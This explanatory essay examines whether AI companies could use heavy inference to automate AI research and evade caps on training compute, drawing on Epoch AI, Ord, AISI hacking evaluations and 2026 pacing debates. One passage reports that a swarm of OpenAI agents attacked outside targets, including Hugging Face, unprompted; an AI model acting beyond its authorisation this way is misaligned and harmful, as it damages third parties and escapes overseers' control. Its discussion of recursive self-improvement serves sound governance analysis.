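# Whether Inference-Heavy AI Could Automate AI Research While Training Compute Is Capped

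## What would a cap on training compute restrict, and what would it leave free?

A training-compute cap is a binding limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. It does not limit the computation used to run the model afterward. This omission matters most when an AI company runs its own models to do AI research, because that research might lead to progress the cap had blocked, without any training run exceeding the limit.

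### How developers make and run a model

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, short pieces that are usually a word or part of one. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights determine how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and other data, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Much of post-training today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring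 behavior more likely.

Post-training once added little to the compute used in training, but it can now take a large share. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it trained Grok 4. A cap that counted only pre-training would have missed roughly half of that total, so "training compute" here means both stages together unless a rule defines it otherwise.

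Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, somewhat more when the text is long. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all used for each token, and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A 10,000-token answer would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth as much. A company that generated 45 trillion tokens with the model would use as much compute on inference as it had on training, but this would not add to the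 training total, which is the only figure a cap applies to.

For years developers improved models mostly by enlarging pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more inference on each question. Using more inference on a task to get a better result is called inference scaling. A developer can do this by having the model reason for longer, make many attempts and keep the best, or search through possible steps towards a solution.

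A compute rule can treat extra inference very differently depending on whether it happens at deployment or during training. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, drew this distinction in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025 and developed it in his October paper. Inference at deployment is extra computation used to serve a request, and its benefit ends with that request. With inference during training, the developer runs the model at high cost, collects the output, and trains a model on it, so some of the benefit ends up in the weights. On Ord's reading of the European Union's AI Act, only inference during training counts as training compute.

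Research inside an AI company falls on both sides of that line. When a company uses its model to write training code, design experiments and analyse the results, it is running inference on a deployed model for its own use. But the research may produce a better way to train the next model. The compute used to discover that method is not counted in the next model's training total, because the company carried over an idea and no training data.

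### Ceilings, growth limits and thresholds

Limits on training compute include fixed ceilings, which forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP, and growth caps, which let the permitted maximum rise by a set factor each year. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose estimate Ord cites, found that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 125. Over the same period, a growth cap of twofold a year would allow a factor of 8, and a fixed ceiling set at the starting level would allow no growth. To stay on the old trend, a company would have to make up a factor of about 16 by other means under the growth cap, or 125 under the ceiling, and both factors would grow every year.

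A compute threshold, unlike a cap, attaches duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute but leaves developers free to build them. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as models "with systemic risk", and their developers must meet additional requirements. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a 10^26 FLOP threshold together with a revenue test to determine which firms must make certain public disclosures. Ord adds that the EU threshold brings oversight only once a company places the model on the European market, so it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

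Even under a binding cap on each training run, a company could run its models as much as it liked. It could also carry out any number of training runs below the limit, including the small trial runs in which researchers test new ideas, and improve its methods and data so that a permitted run produced a better model. The company would keep its chips, and if it couldn't use them for a larger training run, it would have a reason to use them for something else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips needed to train a leading model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it.

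The main reason to cap training compute is that it is easy to count. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it begins, and the largest runs benefit from having all their chips in one data centre, where an inspector could find them, whereas inference can easily be spread over many sites. Training compute has also been a fair proxy for what a model can do, and Ord, despite his doubts about thresholds, still expects the most capable models to be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

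### The debate on pacing in 2026

Early calls to slow AI development focused on training. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported on a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter sought an "immediate pause" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no pause followed.

The debate returned in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.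 The word "automated" reflects a change since 2023. The main worry was now AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, which they do through inference.

The practical meaning of pacing was unclear, and partly still is. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are created. This definition doesn't mention compute. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, described a milder version in a remark that Mowshowitz quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball's version was a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one.

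In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed independent evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

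Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but with a qualification that bears directly on internal use. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked the idea, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

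On 30 November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Some legislators thought these proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control" (quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and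 Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, 2026).

A government might use a cap on training compute to act on these proposals, though none of them is primarily a cap. Anthropic has provided a small example of how one might work. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. In a note to the essay, he acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Research could also offset some of the effect of a legal cap, which would last for years and leave far more computation available for that research.

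### The argument in five claims

The case that inference could defeat a cap is a chain of separate claims.

1. **Extra inference can replace some training.** Given enough additional inference on each task, a model trained below the cap performs as well as one trained above it. The inference multiplier is the factor by which inference per task must rise to achieve this.
2. **A company can afford that inference for its own research.** Ordinary customers may refuse to pay a hundred times the usual price for an answer. A company doing research has only to find the money and chips for its own tasks, and may value the results far more than any customer would.
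3. **The work runs fast enough.** Many copies of a model can work side by side, but a step that depends on the result of an earlier step has to wait for it. If the multiplier comes as longer chains of reasoning, a task that took one hour may take a hundred.
4. **The resulting system can do AI research.** Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, divide the necessary skills into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. A system that does only the engineering still needs people for the rest.
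5. **That research improves AI without larger training runs.** The discoveries have to pay off in models that stay under the cap, and researchers must be able to make them with experiments that the cap permits.

If all five claims hold, capabilities could keep rising fast while every company obeyed the cap. The conclusion depends on all of them. An excellent automated researcher would do little to defeat the cap if confirming each useful discovery required a forbidden training run, and cheap inference would do little if the system using it couldn't tell which experiments matter. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should therefore give the conclusion only about 33 per cent.

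Even partial automation of AI research would weaken a cap. Suppose that training compute would grow fivefold a year without a cap, and that better methods make each FLOP of training worth three times as much every year (the threefold figure is only for illustration). Together these produce a fifteenfold gain a year. A cap that stops the growth in compute leaves only the threefold gain from methods. Now suppose AI systems double the speed at which human researchers find better methods, with people still choosing the problems and checking the work. Two years of improvements then arrive in one, for a ninefold gain. Measured in orders of magnitude, the cap would slow progress by about a fifth, rather than the roughly three-fifths its designers expected.

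## How much training compute can extra inference replace?

Researchers have measured how much inference it takes to replace training compute in board games, programming, mathematics and hacking. By most estimates, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10 to 100 times as much inference to do equally well. If the gap in training compute is too wide, extra inference can't make up for it. How wide a gap it can close depends a good deal on whether answers are easy to check.

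### Ways to spend more inference

The simplest way to replace training compute with inference is longer reasoning, which lets the model split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another approach. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model without such reasoning would need ten times the training compute to score as well on several science and mathematics tests.

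In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Some method, such as software tests, a majority vote or a second model acting as a grader, then has to select the best attempt.

Tree search selects earlier, while the solution is still incomplete. The model proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each is, and spends most of its effort extending the good ones. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero work like this. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses those estimates to look many moves ahead. Each position it examines, called a node, requires one more run of the network.

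In multi-agent work, several copies of a model divide a task or check one another's results. This should help when the task splits cleanly into parts, though coordination also uses tokens. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave models an agent program that let them delegate to subagents, but noted that the same program had done no better than a basic agent with minimal tools on another set of open mathematical conjectures.

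### When do repeated attempts help?

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance of success on each attempt is 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If it is one in a million, 100 attempts give a 0.01 per cent chance, and it takes about 700,000 attempts to reach a 50 per cent chance. If it is zero because the model lacks some necessary idea, no number of attempts will help.

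The formula also assumes that someone can find the successful attempt among the failures. This is easy for a program with good automatic tests or a formal proof that software can check. Without any check, the user must pick one of the 100 answers at random, and the chance of being right falls back to 1 per cent.

An imperfect checker limits how accurate repeated sampling can be. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1 per cent of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't change that proportion, so the final choice is right only about half the time. For a weaker model whose attempts are correct 0.1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 9 per cent. The weaker model therefore needs a better checker as well as more attempts to match the stronger one. This matters for AI research,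 where checking a proposed training method usually means running an experiment.

Real tasks also differ in p, so the formula is too optimistic when applied with their average p. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If it had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem, two runs should have solved about 11. It probably solved fewer because it could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably and had almost no chance at most of the others.

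The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that well-allocated inference can let a small model beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, but that the gain depends on the task and the search or checking method.

### Early estimates, from Hex to language models

The first careful measurement came from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes, saved them at many points during training, and rated the saved versions by having them play one another. He then varied how many nodes versions trained for the 9 × 9 board could search before each move, from 1 to 512.

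A game-playing model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much search compute, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude more, to remain equally strong. Conversely, ten times more training compute cut the search needed by the same factor, until the search was down to a single node. Each model's strength levelled off as its search grew.

Jones was surprised that the rate was so even. He had expected inference to need much less compute than the training it replaced, because a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training must improve play in every position. By the same reasoning, a company with a few valuable research problems can use a lot of inference compute on them without making the model better at anything else.

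Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson's Epoch AI report *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) extended the question to language models. It studied five techniques. Two of them, pruning a model and training a small model for longer, only save inference compute by using more training compute. The other three, tree search, repeated sampling and chains of reasoning, use more inference compute in place of training compute, which is the trade a capped company would need. The report's overall estimates, relative to models such as GPT-4, depended on the type of task.

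| Type of task | Training compute saved | Increase in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or very concrete skills | about 10x | 10x to 100x |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier subtasks | about 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts in parallel | 1,000x to 10,000x | 100,000x to 1,000,000x |

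The evidence for the last row is weak. Villalobos and Atkinson found such large savings only in coding problems and formal mathematics. They got the biggest figures by extending a fitted curve to twice the range of the data, and said they had low confidence in the result. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping, even when a single correct attempt counted as success.

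Their coding data also directly measure how much checking helps. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, wrote many candidate programs for each problem. When any correct candidate counted, an estimated 6 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could replace 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. When the same model, on the same problems, could submit only ten candidates and had to choose them itself, the limit was about 1 order of magnitude of training compute, replaced by 1.45 of inference.

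Using Jones's code and data, Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra tree search could replace at most about 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute, and that this tradeoff disappeared as players approached perfect play. Combining techniques could raise the total to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, but techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They didn't expect future techniques similar to the known ones to replace more than 3 or 4 orders of magnitude. A later Epoch essay, *Train once, deploy many*, likewise puts the workable range at "often a few orders of magnitude".

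They also anticipated the problem that, under a cap, companies might use expensive, more capable versions of their models to speed up their own AI research.

### What published benchmarks suggest in 2026

Those estimates came before reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate in August 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla wanted to know whether inference scaling would make such a ban useless.

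The analysis combined test results published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch's estimates of training compute. It covered graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by the number of tokens produced and the model's training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. The resulting curves show, for each level of training compute, how many tokens models needed to reach a given score.

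To score 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders, which would be a factor of 25. Both figures lie within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for ordinary language tasks. The factor of 14 is close to the factor of 15 from Hex, but the match may be luck because the tasks are so different. On long-document reasoning, models trained with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly ten times the tokens.

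For models from every period, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and in most periods the run that used the most tokens didn't get the best score. Newer models generally kept improving up to larger token budgets than older ones, but the gain per token showed no steady trend. The curves join results from many different models, so a plateau could mean that the models that used many tokens happened to be mediocre. It doesn't prove that any one model would stop improving if given more tokens.

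Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, avoids part of this problem. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model tended to benefit more on the harder tests, perhaps because the smaller one had already made most of the easy gains on the others.

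That pattern is bad for a capped company. If better-trained models gain more from extra inference on harder tasks, the capped model falls further behind on those tasks whenever both sides use more inference. AI research looks more like the harder tests. But each measured slope rests on only two effort settings, low and high, so the factor of five is rough.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Few public runs exist for any combination of training compute, tokens and release date. The tests lean towards science and other subjects with checkable answers, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates with wide margins of error. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the technique with the widest span in the earlier work.

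Finally, the analysis counts tokens, and a token from a small model costs less compute than one from a large model. The compute per token is proportional to N, the number of parameters in use, so the ratio in compute is

(ratio of tokens) × (N of the smaller model ÷ N of the larger model).

The two gpt-oss models use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token, so if the smaller one needed 14 times as many tokens to match the larger, it would need only about 10 times the FLOP. The FLOP ratio would be lower still if the models differed more in size. Under the usual recipe for getting the best model from a fixed training budget, parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times the FLOP. Very long chains of reasoning raise the ratio,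 because each new token takes more computation as the text before it grows.

### Could a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^27 one?

Ord gave a much larger example, suggesting that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. This roughly fits a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By that rule, four orders of magnitude of inference replace 2.8 of training, close to the three in Ord's example.

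The exchange rate in Ord's example is reasonable. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference, replacing three takes about 3,000 times as much inference. At 1.4, it takes about 16,000 times as much. But it is doubtful whether inference can replace that much training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found that it could replace about one order of magnitude for ordinary language tasks and about two for tasks that break into steps. They expected it to replace three or more only where answers are easy to check, and that required 100,000 to a million times more inference, 10 to 100 times what Ord's example allows.

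Ord himself warns that current techniques often reach plateaus where more inference can't help, and that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering. He adds that companies were making progress on this. OpenAI's o3 model put to use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. However, some of o3's advantage came from differences in training, so the comparison doesn't show that a fixed model could have turned the same increase in compute into steady gains.

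Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus "slightly undermine" the example, which seems about right for general ability. The example holds up better for a narrow set of problems. Training improves a model and raises its cost on every task, but a company can choose which tasks get extra inference. Ord imagines someone using 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks. If solutions to those tasks are easy to check, making up for a 1,000-fold gap in training compute is not obviously impossible.

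### Larger budgets at the frontier

Several groups tested leading models in 2026 with far more inference than ordinary benchmarks allow. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raised the token budget on its hacking tasks and found that success rates kept rising. Models solved about 8 per cent of the narrower tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

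The institute also built two long simulated attacks, one of them a 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no plateau. This conflicts with the flattening curves in Ruiloba Portilla's data, but the tasks may explain the difference. An agent attacking a network gets quick feedback on whether each step worked and can use its remaining tokens to try something else, while a model answering a science question gets no such feedback.

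Two other results fit this explanation. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that extra spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS, where the agent investigates an attack as a defender would. AI research includes both types of work. Speeding up slow code gives quick feedback, but choosing a research direction may give none for months.

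Even where the curve keeps rising, each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate, so, as AISI notes, modest gains on hard tasks need exponentially larger budgets. Better models improved the results much more. On the corporate network, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. If every tenfold increase in tokens had gained GPT-4o one more step (59 per cent of its 1.7), it would have needed about eight such increases, or a hundred million times as many tokens, to catch up. The newer model also benefited from 18 months of better methods, which a cap on training compute would still allow, so this comparison doesn't measure how much training compute inference can replace. But it does suggest that extra inference on an old model would be a poor substitute for continuing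 to improve it.

Answers in mathematics can be checked as reliably as in any field. For the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged interesting and hard. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

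Because of a pricing error, the benchmark also became a small test of a larger budget. The researchers didn't yet know Astra's prices, so they used an earlier model's, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore ran until they had cost $545 to $572. The extra money produced one more result, a disproof that cost $405. The researchers left it out of the official score.

They then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all of these attempts, the model settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the model settled two and a half times as many conjectures for about 11 times the cost.

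Astra's success rate varied widely between conjectures. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of the remaining two. For those last two, repeated sampling worked as the formula predicts, because a single attempt would probably have failed. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without success. If each attempt had had even a 2 per cent chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 3 per cent. Astra made only two to five attempts at each of these conjectures, so more attempts might have solved a few of them, but p was probably very low for most.

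Some of those failures may have come from the format. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that writing a proof in Lean can be a project in itself. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. AI also soon solved some of the problems. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The page gives no cost for OpenAI's proofs, so it is unclear how much of that progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

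Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) can help make sense of these results by separating tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference from tasks it can't solve with any amount. For the first group, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. For the second, more reinforcement learning can make a task solvable, largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs well. A cap on total training compute would restrict that reinforcement learning too.

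Toby Ord estimated this trade-off from OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. On these figures, replacing a given factor of reinforcement learning would take only about the square root of that factor in inference, much less than at any of the rates above. But the charts had few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. The low rate also applies only to tasks already within the model's reach.

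### A worked example over three years

Suppose a hypothetical cap limits growth in training compute to a factor of 1.5 a year, when it would otherwise grow fivefold. After three years, the uncapped model would have 125 times the starting compute and the capped model about 3.4 times, a ratio of about 37. This assumes that both models use the same methods.

If replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes r orders of magnitude of inference compute, making up for 37 times less training compute takes 37^r times as much inference compute. The estimates above give very different values for this multiplier.

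| Source of the rate | r | Inference multiplier after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end for ordinary tasks | 1 | 37 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | about 66 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | about 157 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end for ordinary tasks | 2 | about 1,370 |

The figures of 66 and 157 are in tokens. If the capped model were also about six times smaller (the square root of 37), 66 times the tokens would take only about 11 times the FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 97.

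The multiplier applies to the inference the better-trained model would have used, which is larger for longer tasks. The Decoder reports that across 289 software and hacking tasks, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly attributes part of the recent growth in inference to models taking on larger tasks. If the uncapped model needed 50 million tokens for a research task, the capped one would need about 3.3 billion at the rate of 1.16.

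One rate probably does not hold across the whole gap. Ruiloba Portilla measured a gap of about a factor of 10, so applying the result to a factor of 37 goes beyond the data. A factor of 37 is 1.57 orders of magnitude, which is more than the single order Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks, about the most they found for tree search, and within their range for tasks that break into steps. But they started from models that did little reasoning before answering. Models in 2026 already reason at length, and the uncapped model would too, so the capped model would have to add inference compute beyond that level, where the gains are smaller.

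For work with fast and reliable checks, such as making code run faster, a multiplier somewhere between 37 and a few hundred is a fair guess after three years. For work where good ideas are rare and hard to recognise, there may be no multiplier large enough. The training gap also keeps growing while the cap lasts. At the rate of 1.16, each further year multiplies the required inference by about four. After four years the gap would be about 123-fold, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. Of the individual techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson measured, only repeated sampling with checks that take little compute covered a gap that large.

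## Could an AI company afford research inference that customers would not pay for?

An AI company could afford very expensive inference on a few research problems, because one good finding can be worth enough to cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts. Giving every automated researcher that much inference would be much harder, because the company has a limited number of chips and customers want to use them too. Multiplying the inference per researcher by an amount in the range estimated above could cut the number of automated researchers from a million to a few thousand.

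### What is a research finding worth?

A customer who asks a model a question pays for one answer. A company that discovers a better way to train models can use the discovery in every model it trains afterwards. Suppose a new method would save $20 million of compute on each of the next five models, making it worth $100 million. If each attempt to find such a method takes $10,000 of inference, the company breaks even when the chance of success per attempt is

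$10,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.01 per cent.

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the company should expect to make 10,000 attempts and spend $100 million, which is as much as a success returns, so it breaks even on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, it should expect to spend $10 million for the same return. A $10,000 attempt is large by current standards, more than 30 times the $300 limit in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark.

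The $100 million figure is hypothetical but plausible. Using the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its planned IPO, Tom's Hardware estimated that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At that rate, a method that cut this spending by 1 per cent would save about $119 million a year.

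A company can reserve extreme inference for a few valuable problems, as Ord suggests, but those problems soon account for most of the cost. If a research group gives 1 per cent of its tasks 100 times the usual inference, its total use about doubles, and if it gives them 1,000 times the usual amount, total use rises about 11-fold.

### Why would a cap raise that value?

Without a cap on training compute, a company never needs to pay more for a training method than the price of the compute it replaces. For a company planning a $1 billion training run, a method that makes each FLOP 10 per cent more productive has the same effect as another $100 million of compute, so the company should spend at most $100 million to find it.

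Once the run reaches a legal limit, that alternative disappears. The method is then worth the extra profit the company would earn from the better model. If that is $1 billion, the break-even chance of success for a $10,000 attempt falls from 0.01 per cent to 0.001 per cent. A capped company should therefore try ideas that an uncapped one would reject as too unlikely to work.

Two effects reduce the return a company gets from paying for research inference. Capped training runs cost less than the runs they replace, so a method that only makes training cheaper saves less money. A company also can't always keep a training method to itself. If employees take the idea to rivals within six months, the company gets at most six months of advantage for its money, although the whole industry still progresses.

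### What else could the chips do?

The most obvious objection is that chips running research agents could be serving paying customers instead. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the lost revenue. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion serving them, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If it could have sold more at the same average rate, a $10,000 research attempt would have cost up to $68,000 in lost sales, and the break-even chance in the first example would rise to about 0.07 per cent. Fees to resellers would reduce the loss somewhat, as would lower prices for any additional customers, who may pay less than the average one.

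A threshold of 0.07 per cent is still low for a promising problem. Anthropic also seems willing to give up the sales. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", yet by Tom's Hardware's estimates it used at most 27 per cent of its compute to serve paying customers.

Using chips for research also displaces fewer sales when demand is weak. Anthropic commits to compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. If that happened, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips its customers didn't need, and research would be a natural use for those chips.

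Some customers will also pay high prices. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. These totals cover many tasks, so we can't tell from them what anyone pays for a single hard answer. But a drug company or a chip designer can reuse a finding across its products just as an AI company can, and may value it as highly. Internal and commercial use therefore differ only in degree. Such customers would help pay to develop expensive systems, but they would also compete with the AI company's own researchers for time on them.

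Much of the work in an AI company is routine, such as fixing a broken data pipeline or rerunning an evaluation after a small change. Extra inference adds little on these tasks, and a cheap model is usually good enough. The break-even argument applies only to problems where success is valuable and more inference raises the chance of it.

The example also left out the cost of checking, which for a training method usually means training a trial model. If each trial costs $90,000, an attempt costs $100,000 in total and the break-even chance rises tenfold, to 0.1 per cent. A cheap first test can avoid most of this increase. Suppose a $100 test rejects 99 per cent of the failures and keeps every success. Only about one attempt in a hundred then needs the $90,000 trial, so the average cost per attempt is about $11,000 and the break-even chance is 0.011 per cent. For a company with capped training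 compute, a reliable cheap test may be worth more than a large increase in its inference budget. Without such a test, the cost of trials may determine which ideas are worth trying.

### What if the AI costs more than a person?

Ord argues that inference scaling could make the first human-level AI systems more expensive than the people they might replace. If gains had come from pre-training alone, such systems might have cost far less than human labour from the start, and companies would have deployed them at once and used the profits to buy more chips. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise running costs by up to tenfold, so this reinvestment might start later.

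In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems, he said that a system on course to cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour if its developer obtained the last two generations of improvement from inference alone. He also recalled that a preview version of o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle, and he thought a person would solve it for less than $5.

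High prices would delay public use more than internal use. Most employers would compare the AI's price with ordinary wages, while an AI company would compare it with the much higher pay of AI researchers. If a researcher costs the company $500,000 a year for 2,000 hours, that is $250 an hour. This figure is an assumption, and probably a low one for the best-known researchers. A system costing $200 an hour would be too expensive for most office work but cheaper than the researcher. At $1,000 an hour, the company would still prefer people for everyday research, but it might use the system on a few problems where its staff were stuck or where it couldn't hire enough good people at any salary.

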